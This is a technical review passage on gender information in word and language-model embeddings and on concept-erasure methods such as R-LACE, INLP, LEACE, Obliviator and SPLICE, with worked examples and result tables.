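Newer embeddings also reveal gender easily. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) tested nine embedding models on synthetic résumés with short biographies. Classifiers identified the person's gender with 97% to 99.5% accuracy. After names, pronouns and titles were removed, accuracy was still between 74.5% and 80.2%, with GloVe at 75.7% and a large OpenAI model at the top. Adversarial training made applicant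 scoring fairer mainly when the explicit gender words were still in the text, so Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys recommend using it in addition to removing those words.

*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) used the same OpenAI model on application documents such as essays and letters. Given one woman and one man, a simple model could identify which was which 99.6% of the time. The paper warns that a program trained on biased admissions scores will strongly inherit their bias, even if gender isn't an input.

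Findings on whether reducing a language model's internal bias makes its decisions fairer are mixed. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) reports that biases can carry over from pre-trained models to later tasks, although most of the earlier studies it reviews found little transfer. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly by retraining three language models to give stereotyped and counter-stereotyped answers equal probability. They then trained the models to predict people's income, employment and credit, and fairness improved in 23 of 27 comparisons.

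In Llama-3.1, the retraining reduced the gap between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped answers from 0.560 to 0.059, but many of the other improvements were small. On census income data, for example, the difference between the shares of women and men predicted to earn over $50,000 fell only from 0.308 to 0.303. The prompts for this task stated each person's sex, so the model could still use it directly.

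A model can also encode a strong association that has little effect on its decisions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight language models with Chilean surnames that suggest social class. When forced to guess status, Gemini 3.6 Flash assigned high status a probability 62 percentage points higher for upper-class surnames than for common ones. But when it scored otherwise identical applications, the surname made almost no difference. Across the eight models, the strength of the association didn't reliably predict its effect on decisions (r = 0.20, p = 0.63). Eight models are too few to rule out a link, and the result may not carry over from class to gender.

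## Do later erasure methods do better?

Later methods hide gender from linear classifiers almost completely, which hard debiasing doesn't. Hiding it from nonlinear classifiers is harder, but methods from 2026 nearly do. Hiding gender from classifiers doesn't separate the gender in "queen", which is part of the word's meaning, from the gender in "nurse", which is a stereotype. The only method here that has kept one kind while removing the other relies on separate human labels for each.

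Researchers call this work concept erasure. It means changing vectors so that a classifier can no longer predict a chosen attribute from them.

### R-LACE: a contest with stricter rules

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, set up a contest much like the one between Zhang and colleagues' predictor and adversary. One side, the eraser, may only project out k directions. The other side is a linear model that predicts the protected variable z from what remains:

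min over θ, max over P, of Σ loss(z, θᵀPx)

Here x is a word's vector, P is the projection and θ holds the linear model's weights.

The 2018 analogy model is close to this with k = 1, except that its w was slightly too short, so a new classifier could undo the removal, which is impossible with a true projection. The eraser also isn't trained on a task such as completing analogies, so a small k is the only protection for the other information in the vectors.

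When z is a category, such as male or female, no formula gives the best projection. The team therefore also allows partial removals during training, which makes the problem easier to optimize, and converts the result to a true projection at the end. The method is called R-LACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure) after this relaxation.

Training still doesn't converge smoothly. Every 1,000 batches, the team freezes the eraser and trains a classifier against it until the classifier stops improving. They keep the version of the eraser that gives this classifier the highest loss. This guards against the problem Elazar and Goldberg found in 2018, where a newly trained classifier could still recover information that the adversary seemed unable to detect.

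### Which direction should go?

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that when z is a number and the adversary is a linear regression, removing one direction is enough to stop the regression from predicting z. That direction is the covariance between the vectors and z, much as in the earlier calculation for the 2018 adversary, and it may differ from g.

Suppose each vector v has two uncorrelated coordinates with mean zero and variances 1 and 4. Let g = (1, 1)/√2, so z = (v₁ + v₂)/√2, which has variance 2.5.

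Projecting out g leaves only (v₁ − v₂)/√2, which also has variance 2.5. But v₂ varies more than v₁ and so dominates both the sum and the difference. Their covariance is (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5, and a linear model can still explain

(−1.5)² / (2.5 × 2.5) = 36%

of the variance of z.

The covariance between v and z is (1, 4)/√2, which points along the unit vector (1, 4)/√17. Projecting out that direction leaves a multiple of 4v₁ − v₂. The covariance of 4v₁ − v₂ with v₁ + v₂ is 4 × 1 − 1 × 4 = 0, so a linear model fitted to what remains explains none of the variance in v₁ + v₂.

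The two directions are 31 degrees apart. Word vectors also vary more in some directions than in others, which may be one reason the 2018 model's w differs from g in direction. This is an inference, since Zhang and colleagues don't report how their vectors vary.

### Removing directions one at a time

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), an earlier method from *Null It Out* (2020), trains a linear classifier to predict gender, projects out the direction the classifier uses, and trains a new classifier on what remains. It repeats this because other directions usually still carry some gender information.

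INLP can remove more than necessary. In the example above, the best linear predictor of z is g, so the first round would remove g and leave the 36%. The second round would remove the only remaining direction, leaving nothing in the vectors. Removing the covariance direction gives the same protection and keeps one of the two dimensions.

Something similar happens with real vectors. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compares 35 rounds of INLP with a single projection along the difference between the two groups' average vectors. The single projection protected about as well against linear classifiers and changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours, but INLP achieved better WEAT scores.

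### Results on GloVe

Ravfogel and colleagues tested R-LACE on GloVe vectors with 300 numbers per word. They labelled 15,000 words by taking the 7,500 at each end of the he − she direction. Before erasure, a linear classifier recovered these labels perfectly. What happened next depended on which directions the team removed:

| Method | Directions removed | Linear classifier afterwards |
|---|---|---|
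| R-LACE | 1 | about 50%, or chance |
| INLP | 20 | still above chance |
| Main directions from the ten word pairs of 2016 | up to 10 | hardly changed |

The last row is a problem for any method built on the gender direction. If the team computed the directions as in 2016, the ten they removed span all ten pair differences, including she − he. The labels came from she − he, yet a classifier could still recover them after the removal. The remaining directions must contain enough correlated information to predict the labels.

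R-LACE also weakened the associations that WEAT measures. These are the effect sizes after each method removed one direction:

| Association with gender | Original | Word pairs | INLP | R-LACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and arts | 1.57 | 1.56 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| Professions and family | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.15 | 0.78 |
| Science and arts | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.03 | 0.77 |

About half of each association survived R-LACE, though none was still statistically significant (p between 0.062 and 0.073).

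The erasure did little general damage. The correlation with human similarity ratings for the word pairs in SimLex-999 fell only from 0.399 to 0.392, and the nearest neighbours of 15 randomly chosen words barely changed. The only clearly gendered word among the 15 was "sisters", whose nearest neighbour changed from "brothers" to "daughters". Removing gender should have brought "sisters" and "brothers" closer together, so the removed direction may not be purely gender, though one word is weak evidence.

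After R-LACE, nonlinear classifiers still recovered the labels with over 90% accuracy. The team also didn't test gendered analogies. R-LACE has the same problem with these as the 2018 method because it applies one projection to every word, and its labels don't distinguish words that are female by definition from words merely associated with women.

### Results on BERT

The same team also tried to remove gender from BERT, an older language model from Google, using online biographies. They measured how well a linear classifier could identify a person's gender and profession from BERT's vectors. The last column is an average gap between women and men in how often the model correctly identifies their profession:

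| Vectors | Gender | Profession | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 99.3% | 79.1% | 0.145 |
| BERT, R-LACE, 1 direction | 52.5% | 78.9% | 0.109 |
| BERT, INLP, 1 direction | 99.0% | 79.1% | 0.137 |
| BERT, INLP, 100 directions | 53.2% | 71.9% | 0.099 |
| BERT retrained on professions | 96.9% | 85.1% | 0.123 |
| Retrained, then R-LACE, 1 direction | 54.6% | 85.1% | 0.117 |
| Retrained with a linear adversary | 99.2% | 84.9% | 0.124 |

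R-LACE reduced gender prediction to roughly chance by removing a single direction, since always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time. INLP needed to remove about 100 directions and lost seven points of profession accuracy on the original BERT vectors.

The adversary didn't make gender any harder to detect. Its accuracy fell below 55% during training, which researchers commonly read as success, but a new classifier then identified gender 99.2% of the time, slightly more often than in the model retrained without an adversary. With a more complex adversary, the figure was 99.6%. The team used gradient reversal rather than Zhang and colleagues' exact update rule, so this doesn't test the 2018 method directly.

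Hiding gender didn't make the predictions fair either. In the retrained model, R-LACE cut the accuracy of predicting gender from 96.9% to 54.6% but reduced the gap only from 0.123 to 0.117.

### LEACE: the smallest sufficient change

*LEACE* (2023) shows that erasure succeeds against every linear classifier if and only if all groups have the same average vector. Equivalently, every coordinate must have zero covariance with the group labels.

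The average of a linear score over a group equals the score of the group's average vector, so if women and men have the same average vector, every linear score has the same average for both. The paper proves that no linear model can then predict gender better than a constant guess, for any convex loss.

Many transformations meet this condition. The method, also called LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), picks the one that changes the vectors least on average. It rescales the data so that all directions have equal variance, finds the part that correlates with the attribute, converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it. This takes a single calculation and no adversarial training.

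In the two-number example, the formula works out as

r(v) = v − (1, 4) (v₁ + v₂)/5

The sum v₁ + v₂ measures the gender component along g. LEACE then subtracts the amount of each coordinate that typically goes with that much gender. The three options compare like this:

| Transformation | Variance of z that a linear model still explains | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|
| Project out g | 36% | 2.5 |
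| Project out (1, 4)/√17 | 0% | 3.8 |
| LEACE | 0% | 3.4 |

The LEACE output is (4v₁ − v₂)/5 times (1, −1), which has no component along g. So LEACE removes the gender direction and also makes gender linearly unpredictable. The 2018 formula generally can't do both, because it measures and subtracts along the same vector w, while LEACE can use a different direction for each.

### Nonlinear classifiers

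Giving female and male words the same average doesn't remove all information about gender. If female words are at −2 and 2 on some coordinate and male words are at −1 and 1, both groups average zero. A linear classifier can't separate the groups using that coordinate, but one that uses distance from zero identifies every word's group correctly.

In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) found that a nonlinear classifier could still identify gender in real embeddings with over 99% accuracy after linear erasure. They then built a nonlinear eraser, which worked against the type of classifier it was trained on but not against other types. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) still calls the general problem "largely an open problem".

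More recent methods reduce statistical dependence instead of trying to stop one type of classifier from predicting gender. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, use a measure of dependence called HSIC, which in theory is zero only when two variables are independent. Their method, Obliviator, lowers the HSIC between the vectors and gender in small steps, and tries to keep other information accessible at each step. They report that erasure loses less of this other information when the vectors come from more capable language models, because gender is less mixed with other information in those vectors.

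*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) uses an autoencoder whose decoder rebuilds each vector from its code and a gender label. Training lowers both the reconstruction error and the HSIC between the code and gender. Since the decoder receives gender separately, the code doesn't need to contain it.

They compared the two methods on biographies at similar levels of gender accuracy. The ranges for Obliviator cover versions with and without profession labels:

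| Language model | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, autoencoder | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | about 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | about 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | about 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | about 63% | about 81% | 66–74% |

This is a large improvement on linear erasure, though 63% for Llama is still above chance. The method also comes with a proof that a perfectly trained model would erase gender completely and keep everything else, but the proof assumes that everything else is independent of gender. Professions aren't, and Simai and colleagues acknowledge that when gender is entangled with other information, a model can't erase gender completely and keep all of that information.

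### What perfect erasure has to lose

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) proves that a perfectly erased vector can keep at most H(X | A) bits of information about the original vector X, where H(X | A) is the uncertainty that remains about X once the attribute A is known. The proof assumes a finite set of vectors, which is reasonable for a vocabulary.

Suppose a vocabulary contains only king, queen, man and woman, all equally common. Identifying one of them takes 2 bits, and gender accounts for 1 of those. Perfect erasure of gender can therefore keep at most 1 bit, such as whether the word is royal. King and queen then share a vector, so no program can use it to choose "queen" over "king".

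The limit also applies to the amount of information kept, regardless of its meaning, so a method can reach the theoretical optimum and still destroy the relations that analogies need. For example, merging king with woman and queen with man would hide gender just as well and keep the same 1 bit, but the result would be useless for analogies.

Simai and colleagues' decoder might get around this. Given the gender-free code for "king" and the label "female", it should in principle produce "queen". They tested such conversions on biographies and toxic text, but not on analogies. The right result for "doctor" is less clear, because someone would first have to decide which gender label, if any, the word should have.

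### Gender in current models

Gender directions still exist in current language models. In 2025, An and colleagues found that a single direction computed from word pairs often predicts the gender of first names about as well as the whole vector does.

Unlike word2vec, current embedding models also accept any piece of text. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, for example, returns one vector of 3,072 numbers per text, so "male nurse" and "female surgeon" each get their own. One could ask such a model for the female counterpart of "doctor" and allow "female doctor" as an answer, instead of forcing a choice like "nurse". Guilbeault and Desikan measured gender associations in 12 models, including text-embedding-3-large and Alibaba's Qwen3-Embedding.

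These recent studies measure gender with classifiers, pronouns and word scores rather than analogies. They show that current models still encode gender, but not whether these models would complete "he is to doctor as she is to ?" with "nurse".

### Keeping factual gender

The best evidence that erasure can separate valid gender from stereotypes comes from Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*. Their method, SPLICE (SPLINCE in later work), extends LEACE with a second condition. If z is the attribute to remove and y is the information to keep, the transformation P must satisfy

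- P Cov(x, z) = 0
- P Cov(x, y) = Cov(x, y)

Among the transformations that do, SPLICE uses the one that changes the vectors least.

SPLICE was tested on Llama models with unfinished sentences such as "the plumber wanted that". Each profession had a stereotype score, high for plumber and low for nurse, and a factual score, high for waiter and low for waitress. SPLICE removed the stereotype information and preserved the factual information.

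The team then measured how each score affected the model's choice between "he" and "she" as the next word. The figures show how many times the odds of "he" multiply when a score rises by one unit, so 1 means no effect:

| Model | Method | Stereotype score | Factual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| | LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| | SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | None | 3.84 | 20.20 |
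| | LEACE | 0.88 | 16.32 |
| | SPLICE | 0.81 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| | LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| | SPLICE | 0.82 | 13.43 |

Both methods removed the stereotype effect and slightly reversed it. SPLICE kept much more of the factual effect than LEACE in all three models. Holstege and colleagues describe the factual effect as preserved or increased, which is true of the two Llama 2 models but not of Llama 3, where it fell by about 30%. The increases may not be desirable, since the aim was to leave factual gender unchanged.

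This result is encouraging for analogies. SPLICE applies one transformation to every word, so it needs no list of exempt words once the transformation is ready. But people must first score a set of words for both kinds of gender. The vectors must also encode the two kinds in at least partly different directions, because if Cov(x, z) and Cov(x, y) were parallel, no transformation could remove one and keep the other.

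SPLICE's advantage over LEACE also depends on how the transformed vectors are used. The team proves that training a new linear classifier on them without regularization (a penalty on large weights) leads to identical predictions for both methods. Analogy completion compares the vectors directly and trains nothing, so the choice of method could matter there.

### Stereotypes that remain within groups

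Even SPLICE can't remove every linear trace of a stereotype. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this limit applies whenever the attribute to remove is associated with the information to keep. If erasure hides the attribute across the whole dataset but preserves a linear signal for that information, the attribute must remain linearly detectable within at least one subgroup.

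One of their examples is detecting a collapsed lung on chest X-rays without revealing whether the patient has a chest tube. About 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. Suppose a linear score is 1 point higher for a collapsed lung, with or without a tube. The score would then average 0.77 points higher for images with a tube. Erasure requires equal averages, so it has to lower the score of images with a tube by 0.77 points relative to images without one that have the same diagnosis. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can then use this difference to detect the tube.

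The same reasoning applies to words. Words that are female by definition, such as "waitress" and "housewife", are probably also more likely to carry female stereotypes. If so, a method that keeps definitional gender but hides stereotypes overall must leave stereotypes detectable among words with the same definitional gender. Neutral words such as "nurse" and "surgeon", where debiasing matters most, could therefore still be distinguishable by gender.

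He and colleagues propose a version of LEACE that removes the attribute within each subgroup instead. For words, this would equalize the average vectors of female-stereotyped and male-stereotyped words among the neutral words, and separately among the gendered ones. The difference between "king" and "queen" could then stay, along with any stereotype inferred from it. The method again requires both kinds of labels to fit the transformation, but not to apply it to new words. Their experiments cover only faces and chest X-rays, so the method's effect on analogies is unknown.
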